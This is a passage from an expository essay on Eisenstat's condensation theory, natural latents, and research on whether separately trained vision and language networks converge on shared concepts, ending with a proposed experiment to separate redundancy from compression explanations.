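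where the sum covers every S that has a member in Q. The latents we read determine the answers, so χ(Q) is never less than H(X_Q), the joint entropy of the observables in Q. A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every Q.

### Five random bits

Suppose A, B, n1, n2 and n3 are independent fair bits, and the observables are

X1 = (A, B, n1), X2 = (A, B, n2), X3 = (A, n3).

The obvious model puts A in Λ₁₂₃, B in Λ₁₂ and each remaining bit in its own latent. Answering a question about X1 then requires 3 bits (A, B and n1), a question about X3 requires 2 (A and n3), and a question about X1 and X2 together requires 4. The table compares this model with other ways of storing the same bits.

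| What the model stores | Score for {1} | Score for {3} | Score for {1, 2} | Score for {1, 2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in Λ₁₂₃, B in Λ₁₂, the rest separately | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| A and B in Λ₁₂₃, the rest separately | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| X1, X2 and X3 separately | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| All five bits in Λ₁₂₃ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lowest possible score | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Only the first model is a perfect condensation. The model that puts everything in a single latent is optimal by Shannon's standard, since five random bits can't be encoded in fewer than 5 bits, but someone who asks only about X3 has to read 3 bits too many. The second model's only fault is that the same person has to read B.

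No single natural latent covers all three observables. X1 determines A, B and n1, while X3 determines only A and n3, so anything that both determine is a function of A. But X1 and X2 still share B once we know A, so a latent that mediates has to include B, and X3 gives no information about B. We could apply the redundancy test to pairs instead and get A and B for X1 and X2, but only A for either of them with X3. Condensation finds both shared bits in one model and records which observables each belongs to.

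### Redundancy inside a compression theory

The amount by which a score exceeds the minimum has two parts:

χ(Q) − H(X_Q) = [Σ H(Λ_S | larger latents) − H(latents read)] + H(latents read | X_Q).

The part in brackets counts information we read more than once, and the other part counts information we read that the answers don't contain. Neither can be negative, so in a perfect condensation both must be zero for every set of questions.

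Eisenstat's Theorem 5.10 gives two requirements for this. First, each latent must be a function of each individual observable it contributes to. Second, given the latents whose sets strictly contain S, Λ_S must be independent of all the others except those whose sets lie inside S.

The first requirement is the redundancy condition, although the theory started only from description length. It follows from letting visitors ask a single question. A clerk asked about X1 has to fetch Λ₁₂, and if X1 doesn't determine Λ₁₂, some of what the clerk fetches is irrelevant. The second requirement serves the same purpose as mediation.

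Condensation requires redundancy, so it also fails for two random bits and their parity. No two of the three bits share any information, so any latent that contributes to more than one of them must be constant. That leaves three independent latents, which can't produce three dependent bits. Demski traces such failures to negative interaction information. Interaction information is the information two variables share minus the information they share once we know a third. For the parity bits, it is 0 − 1 = −1 bit.

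The models that come closest each use 1 bit too many, but on different questions. If we store the three bits separately, the question about all three needs the extra bit. If we store only the two random bits and also tag both for questions about the parity, the question about the parity alone needs it. We could equally well store a different pair, and then the question about whichever bit we left out would need it.

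The four lists have the same problem. Ann has to read 5.6 million bits instead of 2.8 million to answer a question about the sums, because she needs both original lists, and Ben has to read just as many to answer a question about the first list. We can use condensation to work out which questions require more reading with each program, but not to decide which program has the right concepts.

### What two condensations must have in common

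Suppose Ann and Ben each have a perfect condensation of the same observables and assign them the same probabilities. For any set S, take Λ_S and all the latents whose sets contain S. By Theorem 5.15, Ann's group of latents and Ben's corresponding group determine each other.

This follows from the theorem about mediators and redundant latents. Suppose S = {1, 2} in a model with three observables. Ann's Λ₁₂ and Λ₁₂₃ are functions of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, so they are redundant. Ben's Λ₁₂ and Λ₁₂₃ are his only latents that contribute to both X1 and X2. Given these two, his other latents for X1 are independent of his other latents for X2, so the pair mediates between X1 and X2. Ben's pair therefore determines Ann's, and by the same argument hers determines his. A larger set needs one more application of the theorem for each extra observable.

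The theorem matches groups of latents but not always single latents. In the example with five bits, Ben could store the parity of A and B, instead of B itself, in Λ₁₂. Anyone who reads Λ₁₂ also reads A and can work out B from the two, so his scores are also perfect. Ann's B is then independent of each of Ben's latents on its own, although his Λ₁₂ and Λ₁₂₃ together determine it.

This partly answers the objection that redundancy doesn't favour the speed and temperature of a spinning gear over mixtures of the two. Condensation separates two concepts using observables that reveal one without the other. Suppose we observe patches of the gear and add a thermal camera that detects only temperature and a film that shows only speed. If the two quantities vary independently and every reading is accurate, a perfect condensation must have one latent that the patches share with the camera and another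 that they share with the film. These can only be temperature and speed, up to relabelling. With the camera but no film, temperature is still fixed, but the other latent could be speed or speed times temperature.

Errors add up as they did for natural latents. If both agents' scores exceed the minimum by at most ε bits for every set of questions, then Ben's group leaves at most (2k − 1)ε bits of Ann's unknown, where k is the number of observables in S. This follows from applying the coin's error bound at each step of the proof. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.9 bits.

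Theorem 6.8, which Eisenstat calls the objectivity theorem, is more flexible. It lets us choose which of Ben's latents to compare with Ann's, so we can include nearby ones if they contain some of the information. The error bound depends on how well the observables reveal Ann's latents and on how far Ben's latents are from satisfying the independence requirement.

### From condensations to natural latents and back

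A perfect condensation contains a weak natural latent for any group of observables. It consists of every latent that contributes to at least two members of the group. In the example, the weak natural latent for all three observables consists of A and B, and any two of the observables are enough to recover both bits. If the condensation's scores are within ε of the minimum, the errors in mediation and weak redundancy are at most ε.

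A strong natural latent requires all the information shared within the group to be in latents that contribute to every member. X1 and X2 meet this condition because A and B each contribute to both. The group of all three doesn't, because B contributes to only two of its members.

We can also turn a natural latent into a condensation by putting it in the latent that contributes to every observable, giving each observable a latent of its own, and making the other latents constant. The score for all the observables together is then H(Λ) + H(X1|Λ) + ... + H(Xn|Λ), the same sum we used to find the saving from a shared latent. If the natural latent's two errors are each at most ε, every score is within 2ε of its minimum.

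Condensation measures both kinds of error as bits that someone reads unnecessarily, as the two batches of coin flips show. Suppose the shared latent records which of ten classes the first batch's share of heads falls into. Answering a question about the second batch alone then requires reading 0.4 bits more than the minimum, which is the redundancy error. Answering a question about both batches requires reading 1.0 bit more than the minimum, which is the mediation error. Without the shared latent, questions about single batches require no extra bits, while a question about both requires 3.9 extra bits.

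Wentworth and Lorell's uniqueness result for natural latents is a special case of Theorem 5.15. If the shared latent contributes to every observable, there are no larger latents to group with it, so the theorem matches Ann's latent directly with Ben's.

### Concepts that take many observations to find

Perfect condensation is a very strict standard. If each of the 2,000 flips is a separate observable, no single flip reveals much about the bias. Suppose the latent again records one of ten classes for the bias. Every question then takes 3.3 bits for the class, which reduces the bits needed for each flip from 1 to about 0.73. The latent therefore saves bits only when someone asks about at least 13 flips at once. When a perfect condensation exists, it uses the fewest bits for every set of questions, but here the best model depends on which sets are common.

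The coin example is harder to handle if the notebooks contain actual strings of digits. A single flip takes at least one digit to write down, even if the coin lands heads 99.999% of the time, so knowing the bias doesn't shorten the record. One solution is to make each observable a long run of flips. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, would prefer symbols that count as different numbers of bits. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the symbol for heads would count as 0.15 bits and the symbol for tails as 3.3. He says he isn't sure how best to develop this version.

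*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a looser standard, "almost perfect condensation". The model must have a limited number of latents and approximately satisfy the independence requirement. Each latent must also be nearly determined by any sufficiently large group of the observables it contributes to, but it need not be determined by each one alone. If the latents also contribute to sets that differ from one another by enough observables, Eisenstat expects two such models to match latent by latent. Without that condition, a few of Ben's latents should still determine each of Ann's.

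His example uses a bag of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of one roll of each of two dice, and the latents are the biases. Suppose there are ten dice and 1,000 sums for each of the 45 pairs. Each die then contributes to 9,000 sums, and it shares only 1,000 of them with any one other die. A single sum is weak evidence about either die's bias, but thousands of sums can be enough to estimate it accurately.

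A random walk, which goes up or down one step at each tick, shows why two people's latents may not match one to one. Ann records the position at tick 500 of 1,000, then the positions halfway through each half, and so on. Ben divides the walk at different ticks, so few of his latents match hers exactly. But if he has recorded the positions at ticks 496 and 504, they reduce the uncertainty about the position at tick 500 from 5.5 bits to 1.5. Eisenstat asks whether this is the best match possible, and whether the same analysis applies to more realistic physical models.

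He also notes that the looser standard has no clear relation to compression. Low conditioned scores do imply both the approximate independence and the ability to recover each latent from the observables, but the looser standard implies low scores only with a stronger recovery requirement.

### The given variables

Eisenstat calls X1, ..., Xn the "given variables" rather than observable variables because, according to Demski's review, dividing our observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme on them. Demski suggests thinking of the given variables as questions we care about, which may involve concepts we already have.

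*Condensation and relevance* likens the record of which latents contribute to which questions to a library's card catalogue, which readers use to find what to fetch. Ann and Ben have to agree that the given variables exist, but they don't have to agree on their values. For example, they could agree that a thermometer has a reading without either having seen it. This is a weaker assumption than agreement about the world in general, but the agreement theorems still depend on it and on shared probabilities.

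Goals enter condensation through the choice of questions, which can create or remove concepts. In the example with five bits, if nobody asks about X3, A and B belong in a single latent. If people instead ask about X1 and X2 only as one combined question, B becomes a private detail of that question, like n1 and n2.

Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests that there is one universally correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants to explain what agents have in common without assuming that such a representation exists. Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this difference, because it still singles out a correct set of latents wherever a perfect condensation exists. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Theorem 5.15 leaves very little freedom once the questions and probabilities are fixed,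 and natural latents also depend on a choice of observables.

Demski has doubts about the information desk. It seems artificial to make clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag when they could learn from a first notebook which others they need. The theory also depends on visitors asking several questions at once. If they asked only one at a time, storing each answer separately would do as well as any other method, as the first two columns of scores in the table show. Demski suggests counting storage in the score as well. Storing X1, X2 and X3 separately takes 8 bits, while storing A and B once takes 5, so shared concepts would be worth keeping even for a visitor with a single question. He hasn't worked out whether an agreement theorem would still hold after this change.

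The clerks also calculate for free, so condensation ignores the cost of computation, as the theory of natural latents does.

### Pointing at a drink

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* considers how a customer and a bartender who both predict with short programs could coordinate on a category from a single example. The customer points at a drink, the bartender checks by pointing to a picture on the menu, and the right drink arrives. They have far too little evidence to learn each other's categories from examples.

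Suppose first that the bar serves only one kind of drink. The bartender and the customer each look for a string that is natural over all the drinks they have seen, using the definition of "natural" based on shortest programs. The bartender makes a new drink by combining the bartender's string with fresh random detail. A short program can convert the bartender's string into the customer's, so the new drink also fits the customer's description of the old ones.

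When there are several kinds of drink, both agents try to sort the drinks into groups so that each group has a nontrivial natural latent and different groups share no information. If such a sorting exists, it is the only one, because two drinks must go in the same group exactly when they share information. The agents therefore find the same categories and describe each in approximately equivalent ways.

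Real categories usually overlap too much for this. If X1, X2 and X3 were drinks, A might be what all drinks have in common. The three would belong in one group, but that group has no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell answer that agents can take shared background knowledge for granted. Once both agents know A, X1 and X2 form one category and X3 falls outside it. Condensation doesn't need this step, because it keeps A as a latent alongside B. The background knowledge still needs an explanation, and Wentworth and Lorell guess that natural latents organise most of it too.

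The post assumes that both agents use the same programming language and start with matching background knowledge. If their languages differ, the interpreter between them could be longer than the whole description of a cocktail. The post also assumes that the agents have already divided the room into the same individual drinks, which Wentworth and Lorell call their "most egregious simplification". Condensation makes the same assumption by taking its variables as given.

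### Scoring the features of a language model

Eisenstat's paper describes good condensations but doesn't give a method for finding them. Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) used the conditioned score to compare existing methods for extracting concepts from language models. One method, the sparse autoencoder, describes a network's internal state with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which the state varies most. Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no latent and tagged it with the word positions it carried information about.

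In artificial data with seven planted concepts, each present 15% of the time, the autoencoder's features achieved 86% of the best possible saving. The autoencoder did best when Kirchner counted each feature as present 15% of the time, although the score did not specify that rate. It also did better than principal components on the first eight words of children's stories, where its top feature detected the opening "once upon a time there was a", which is relevant to every position.

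A third test gave the opposite result. The network GPT-2 small read five random words and then the first one again, and the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared twice. Each autoencoder feature picked out one word and was active about 2% of the time, so four features carry only about 0.56 of the 5.6 bits needed to identify the word. Each principal component split the list roughly 20 to 80, so four components can carry up to 2.9 bits. Autoencoders assume that concepts are rare yes-or-no properties, so Kirchner concludes that the score measures how well a method's assumptions fit the concepts in the data.

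The choice of given variables also affected the results. When the variables were the words in random twelve-word windows from web pages, no method saved more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner doesn't conclude that ordinary text lacks shared concepts, because the third or seventh word of a random window has no particular role. Observables such as noun phrases or clauses might work better.

None of these experiments tests the agreement theorem. Kirchner suggests training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts with the same tags, but hasn't yet done so.

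## Concepts in separately trained neural networks

Researchers have already compared whole networks the way Kirchner proposed comparing autoencoders. Each layer of a network produces its own embedding of a picture or a sentence, so researchers can check how similar two networks' embeddings of the same inputs are. The redundancy and compression tests both lead to predictions about the results, although neither is a theory of how networks learn.

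### What redundancy predicts

If two networks meet the conditions of the translatability theorem, each network's internal state must determine any natural latent over the observables, but the rest of their states could be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect networks to represent the natural latent itself.

One reason is limited bandwidth. Suppose a network reads X1, stores a summary Z of it, and predicts X2 from Z alone. If Z keeps everything that X1 reveals about X2, then

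I(X1; X2|Z) = I(X1; X2) − I(Z; X2) = 0,

so Z mediates between X1 and X2. Every mediator determines the natural latent Λ, so Z must contain Λ and needs at least H(Λ) bits. If Z has no more room than that, it can't contain anything else.

For example, a network that reads one of the two prints of Dennett's bars and predicts the other needs only the nine colours. If its summary can hold only 9 bits, any two networks that predict as well as possible must store almost exactly the same thing, up to relabelling. If the summary can hold 20 bits, both networks must still store the colours, but each can fill the other 11 bits with anything. Real networks can hold far more. A language model whose internal state is 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits after every word. That space has to hold many concepts at once, so it may still be scarce, but we can't tell from the argument how scarce.

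Limited bandwidth leads to some agreement even without a natural latent, because any two networks that predict X2 from X1 need the same minimal summary. But that summary can depend on the direction of prediction. With one moisture sensor on each roof, a network that predicts the west reading from the east one must store the east reading, while one that predicts east from west must store the west reading, and the two readings differ on 18% of days. If there is an exact natural latent, the minimal summary is the same in both directions, so even networks with different prediction tasks should share it.

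The other reason is robustness to individual inputs. If a network must reach the same conclusion from X1 alone as from X2 alone, that conclusion is redundant. The natural latent is the largest redundant latent, so the conclusion must be a function of it. Developers train some image networks in nearly this way, showing them two crops of one photograph and rewarding similar embeddings. Most crops of a dog reveal its species, but few reveal the angle of its tail. A network could meet this requirement by giving every photograph the same embedding, so training must also push it to keep as much information as it can.

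Neither argument is a theorem about training. Like the theorem, both also require identical predictions, and the example of the working and broken channels showed that nearly identical predictions may not be enough.

### What compression predicts

A learner that compresses its data should adopt a pattern if the pattern saves more bits than it takes to state. For instance, a regularity that takes 1,000 bits to state and saves 0.01 bits per sentence breaks even after 100,000 sentences. A network trained on 10 million sentences should therefore learn it, while one trained on 10,000 shouldn't. The number of bits needed to state a pattern depends on the coding language, which for a neural network means the functions that its architecture and training method favour. Networks should therefore converge only to the extent that their data, biases, computing limits and tolerance of error are similar.

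Even then, when several patterns save bits, compression alone doesn't lead two networks to learn the same one. Jones and Brown could both keep winning their bets using different patterns, and Ann's and Ben's different programs for the four lists were equally short.

The two tests agree about features such as the colour of a bus, which appears in many parts of a picture. Recording the colour once saves bits, so learning it also helps with compression. The tests make different predictions about a rule that sets one number to the remainder when the sum of two others is divided by a fixed number. Such a rule can save as many bits as the colour of the bus. If only savings mattered, networks should be equally likely to share the rule and the colour, but the redundancy test guarantees agreement only about the colour.

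### The shared-data explanation

Networks might also learn similar concepts because people made their data. People decide what to photograph, which pictures to publish and which details to mention in a caption. Adding satellite images and medical scans would make the data more varied, but people also designed the satellites and scanners and chose where to point them. Most of the networks that researchers compare also use a similar architecture, the transformer, which might be another reason their concepts are similar.

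This explanation is a special case of the compression account, in which shared data and shared biases are two of the conditions for convergence. It is also compatible with the translatability theorem, which only covers networks that predict the same observables. It conflicts with the broader natural abstraction hypothesis that minds would find largely the same concepts even in data no human had selected. To test that hypothesis, researchers have to vary the source of the data.

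### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging toward a shared statistical model of reality. Their best-known evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the closest embeddings in a vision network. For its caption, they found the ten other captions with the closest embeddings in a language network. The neighbour overlap is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, and unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance. More capable language models had a higher overlap with vision networks, although they had learned only from text.

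Later studies have questioned how researchers measure this similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can look more similar for two reasons unrelated to what they have learned. First, larger embeddings can raise the score by chance. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), another common measure, compares the similarities between all pairs of items. Two sets of random embeddings, with 1,024 numbers for each of 1,024 items, have a CKA of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Second, networks with more layers give more chances for a high score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best result. Networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 such pairs, and the best of 768 chance scores is higher than a typical one.

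Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that the pictures no longer matched them, and repeating the whole search for the best layers many times. If only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed τ, a real score s becomes

(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability, and afterwards the correlation was only 0.45. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree about which items are close to each other, but not about the distances between them.

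*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes how to interpret this contrast, because CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA is global and uses exact distances, while neighbour overlap is local and uses only which items are close. To separate these differences, the paper joins all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts how many links two networks share. This global measure also rose with capability after the correction. When linked items also had to be at similar distances, agreement was much weaker at both the local and global scales.

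Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that this tree measure is less global than it seems. Every spanning tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language networks shared. They also found that the correction can remove a real trend when it is applied to the best of many layers. For one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they used a fixed layer instead, either the middle one or the last, the corrected trend kept its original direction. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall arrangement of embeddings converges.

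None of these corrections can rule out the shared-data explanation. Shuffling the captions tests whether two networks agree more than they would by chance, but networks that had learned the same human habits of description would also pass this test.

### Coarse and fine agreement

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, each picture has few close matches, so two networks may give it the same neighbours because there are no better ones. If only two of the pictures show cars, both networks will probably place them near each other. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour in the vision network may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the nearest in the language network may be a caption about the same model of car.

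Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection. With ten neighbours per item, the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Two networks of the same kind, such as two language models, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collections. When the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection, the agreement between vision and language networks was stable. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 neighbours, so this agreement shows only that the two networks put roughly the same kinds of things together.

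These results are close to what the redundancy test predicts, although Koepke and colleagues present them as evidence against convergence. A picture and its caption are observables with different contents. Both may show that there is a car, but the caption may not mention the angle, and the picture may not show the year the car was made. A vision network and a language network should therefore share the broad category and differ on much of the rest, while two vision networks both receive the whole picture.

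Longer captions are a better test because they put more of the picture's contents into the text. In an experiment with 1,000 categories of photographs and captions of up to 500 words, agreement between the two kinds of network rose with caption length but levelled off between 100 and 250 words. Even then, agreement was well below that between two vision networks. Koepke and colleagues concluded that missing descriptions weren't the main obstacle and that the two kinds of network organise the same details differently. This is plausible, but even 500 words contain only a few thousand bits, far fewer than a photograph, so some of the remaining gap could come from missing information.

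The experiment also doesn't clearly show that the disagreement between vision and language networks is in the fine details. Koepke and colleagues ranked all the pairs of items by distance and compared the rankings between networks. Within a single category, agreement between vision and language networks was 77–85% of the agreement between vision networks. For the average embeddings of whole categories, it was about 84%. It fell to 51–58% only when they ranked all the photographs together.

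Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the agreement on the Wikipedia pictures was strongest in the networks' later layers, though not in the last one. When they reduced the embeddings to their directions of greatest variation, about 100 dimensions preserved most of the agreement, whereas the language models' full embeddings had between 1,536 and 5,120. One would expect this if pictures and captions shared a fairly small body of information and each network also stored a great deal that only its own kind of data reveals. This result doesn't show that the 100 dimensions are a natural latent, because nobody measured whether they account for everything a picture and its caption have in common.

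### More capable language models

The Platonic hypothesis also predicts that agreement will keep growing as models improve. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the recent models agreed with vision networks less than the earlier trend implied. The trend line predicted their agreement scores less accurately than a single average would have.

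Herbst and colleagues suspected that Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of the picture, were hiding the trend in recent models. They tested 21 language models on several collections of captioned pictures. The correlation between a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its agreement with a vision network was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions but 0.66 for careful, detailed ones. It was still 0.59 when they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so quality seems to matter more than length. With better captions, the trend reappears for recent models, but only in samples of 1,024 pictures, where neighbour overlap measures coarse agreement.

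Their results also depended on which ability they measured. Agreement with vision networks correlated with scores on a test of school science (0.73) but not significantly with scores on arithmetic word problems. The redundancy test would predict something similar, since pictures reveal a lot about animals and materials and very little about arithmetic. But people also write about animals, and they photograph animals more often than arithmetic, so the shared-data explanation predicts the same result.

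### Neighbours are not translations

Neighbour overlap isn't a good measure of translatability, which requires only that one network's latent be a function of the other's. Suppose two networks both record the colour and shape of every object. The first gives colour ten times as much weight as shape, and the second does the opposite. A red cup's nearest neighbours are other red things in the first network and other cups in the second. The networks' neighbour overlap could be close to zero, but we can convert one set of embeddings into the other exactly by rescaling two numbers.

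Shi and colleagues proved that something like this can happen in a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input into an embedding and then reconstructs the input from it. The reconstruction step can undo any stretching of the embeddings, so good reconstruction doesn't determine the distances between them. Whether two runs produce the same distances depends on the training procedure. Experiments with these simple networks confirmed the theory's main predictions, but several of them failed in larger trained networks, which fall outside its assumptions.

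Low overlap is therefore weak evidence against the redundancy test. Two networks can also group pictures the same way but store different details about each one, so high overlap isn't strong evidence for the test either.

A direct test of translation is to try converting one network's embeddings into the other's. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear conversion exists between typical vision and language networks. A linear map from one network to another requires every exact relation among the first network's embeddings to hold in the second. In language models, for example, the difference between the embeddings of "Paris" and "France" is close to the difference between those of "London" and "UK". Gideoni and colleagues collected pictures for 746 concepts and checked 15,455 such analogies.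 The right concept was among the ten best answers more than 75% of the time in every text model, but less than 45% of the time in every vision model. Guessing would achieve only about 1%.

A relation that holds in text but not in vision rules out only an exact linear map from text to vision. A map from vision to text could still exist, because it would only have to preserve the relations found in vision. Translation between natural latents also doesn't have to be linear. And a photograph of Paris doesn't show that the city is the capital of France, so the redundancy test gives no reason to expect a vision network to contain that relation.

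Gideoni and colleagues argue that larger models won't remove the mismatch, because it comes from the data. They found that a vision network can represent two photographs almost identically while their captions are quite different, or the reverse. For example, two captions about small birds on branches had a similarity of 0.97, while the photographs had a similarity of −0.06. If their argument is right, it counts against the strongest form of the Platonic hypothesis, but it is compatible with the redundancy test, which predicts agreement only about the information that both kinds of data contain.

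Gideoni and colleagues' other experiment revealed a more serious problem for practical translation. Developers often build a model that handles both pictures and text by joining a vision network to a language network and training the connection on paired examples. The experiment found that the combined model could fail to recognise a concept that both networks already knew if the paired examples had left it out. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that a network can learn it from examples of other concepts.

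Other attempts at translation have been more successful. Herbst and colleagues cite Zhang and others (2025), who connected separately trained vision and language models with small additional layers and a limited number of paired examples. The combined model outperformed CLIP, a well-known model trained on pictures and captions together. That would be hard to achieve if the two kinds of network had little information in common.

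### Translating without paired examples

Jha and colleagues went further in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) by translating between text-embedding models without paired examples. They had embeddings of different texts from each model and no list of which embeddings meant the same thing. Their method relies partly on cycle consistency, which means that translating an embedding into the other model's form and back should return the original. For several pairs of models, the translations came close to the second model's own embeddings of the same texts.

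Cycle consistency isn't enough to identify the right translation. If each model's points were just the four corners of a square, rotating the square by a quarter turn would translate every point wrongly, yet the opposite rotation would still recover all the original points. The method can work only because real collections of text have a lopsided shape, with some topics more common or more closely related than others. Both models have to preserve enough of this shape for a program to match the two collections.

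This is better evidence of translatability than neighbour overlap, because the translations are explicit and nobody supplied the correct ones. But the models had learned from human-written text, often from the same parts of the internet, and most had similar architectures, so we can't tell from this result whether redundancy or shared data explains the translatability. We also can't separate redundancy from compression, because nobody varied how many parts of a text revealed a given feature. Koepke and colleagues also caution that much of the work on matching networks without paired examples uses restricted settings, such as collections with only 100 categories, and that these results don't carry over to realistic combinations of pictures and text.

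### The same data, different features

Networks with the same data and architecture do not always agree, so shared data and architecture are not enough to produce shared concepts. Nielsen and colleagues found such disagreement when they trained the same image classifier twice. *Natural Abstractions* collects similar results from earlier research. Different training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently to new tasks, and early comparisons of image networks found some features in one network but not in another.

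In the most relevant of these earlier results, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found in 2023 that networks trained to combine two elements of a mathematical group learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same order of training data. One example of such a task is adding two numbers and keeping the remainder. Neither element alone reveals anything about the answer, so the answer is synergistic, and the redundancy test doesn't predict that the networks will represent it in the same way. But the study had no comparable task with a redundant answer, so we can't tell whether redundancy would have led the networks to learn the same representations.

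Other evidence of agreement doesn't depend on human-made data. *Natural Abstractions* quotes a survey of neuroscience by Kirchner, who notes that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at particular angles. Image networks learn similar detectors. Evolution could explain some of the similarity between animals, but not their similarity to networks. Both tests predict such detectors, because an edge usually continues from one small patch of a scene to the next and knowing about it saves bits. Only some mammals arrange these neurons in pinwheels around a central point, so brains can share a feature without laying it out the same way.

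The evidence for more complex concepts is weaker. Researchers easily recognise an edge detector, but some neurons are harder to interpret because they respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If researchers mostly report the features that look familiar, networks will appear more alike than they are.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero also tests the shared-data explanation, because it learned chess by playing against itself and never studied human games. *Natural Abstractions* includes it among the cases in which a machine rediscovered human concepts. But people supplied the rules, and anyone who plays to win by the same rules has a reason to notice the same threats. The case therefore shows that agreement doesn't always require human examples, but it leaves open whether agents with different tasks would agree.

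Wentworth also makes the weaker claim that people could learn natural abstractions they don't yet use. If so, people should be able to learn concepts that only a machine has found.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (PNAS, 2025), Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal states for concepts that seemed to be missing from human play, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions.

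The study tested only four players, and practice alone may explain part of their improvement. It shows that at least some expert humans can use a few of a machine's concepts, but not what share of them people can learn, because the researchers kept only concepts that they could first teach to another neural network. If these concepts were new to the grandmasters, the study is also evidence against full convergence, because centuries of human play hadn't produced them.

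The study can't separate redundancy from compression. That would require measuring how many bits each concept saves in describing AlphaZero's play, and testing whether the concept can be inferred independently from different parts of a game. A long-term plan that shows in many separate moves might be a natural latent, while a tactic that depends on the exact position of every piece probably isn't.

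### An experiment that could separate the tests

To separate the tests, an experiment has to vary how redundantly a feature appears while keeping the number of bits it saves constant. Suppose each training example has 19 patches, each showing one symbol. The table describes five independent features that together fill the patches. In the last row, two patches show random symbols, each standing for six binary digits, and a third shows the parity of each pair of digits.

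| Feature | Patches | Bits if coded separately | Bits in a joint code | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 2 symbols, copied | 7 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| One of 4 symbols, copied | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| One of 8 symbols, copied | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| One of 64 symbols, copied | 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Two of 64 symbols and their parity | 3 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

Many networks would learn to predict hidden patches from visible ones. Researchers would then check whether they could translate each feature from one network to another. They would have to compare small parts of the networks, because the full internal state might contain every visible patch, which would make translation trivial.

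Each feature saves 6 bits per example, so if savings alone decided what networks share, they should share all five features equally often. The redundancy test predicts that networks will share the four copied features. It makes no such prediction for the parity feature, because one network might store the first two symbols while another stored the first and third. If robustness to missing inputs also matters, networks should share the feature with seven copies most reliably. When each patch has a 50% chance of being hidden, at least one of seven copies is visible in 99% of examples, compared with 75% for two copies.

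Computing limits could spoil this comparison, because parity is usually harder for networks to learn than copying. If researchers stopped training too early, networks might differ in how they represent parity only because some hadn't learned it. Researchers should train every network until it predicts each kind of hidden patch almost as well as possible. Even then, the training method might favour one way of storing parity, which would be a shared bias of the kind that compression allows for.

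The same experiment could test the shared-data explanation. Matched pairs of networks would have the same architecture and training examples, while unmatched pairs would have different architectures, separate examples and different pictures for the same symbols. If only the matched pairs shared the copied features, the agreement would come from their common training rather than from redundancy. If the unmatched pairs also shared the copied features but not parity, that would be good evidence for the redundancy test, at least for simple artificial data.

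Researchers have already done parts of this. Kirchner planted known concepts in artificial data but didn't compare separately trained networks. Shi and colleagues compared thousands of training runs of simple models, but they varied the training procedure and the objective. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and others, who found that agreement between different kinds of network depends on how much of the information in their data is shared and how much is unique to each. That result fits the redundancy test and the compression test equally well, because adding shared information to two observables also makes them more compressible together.
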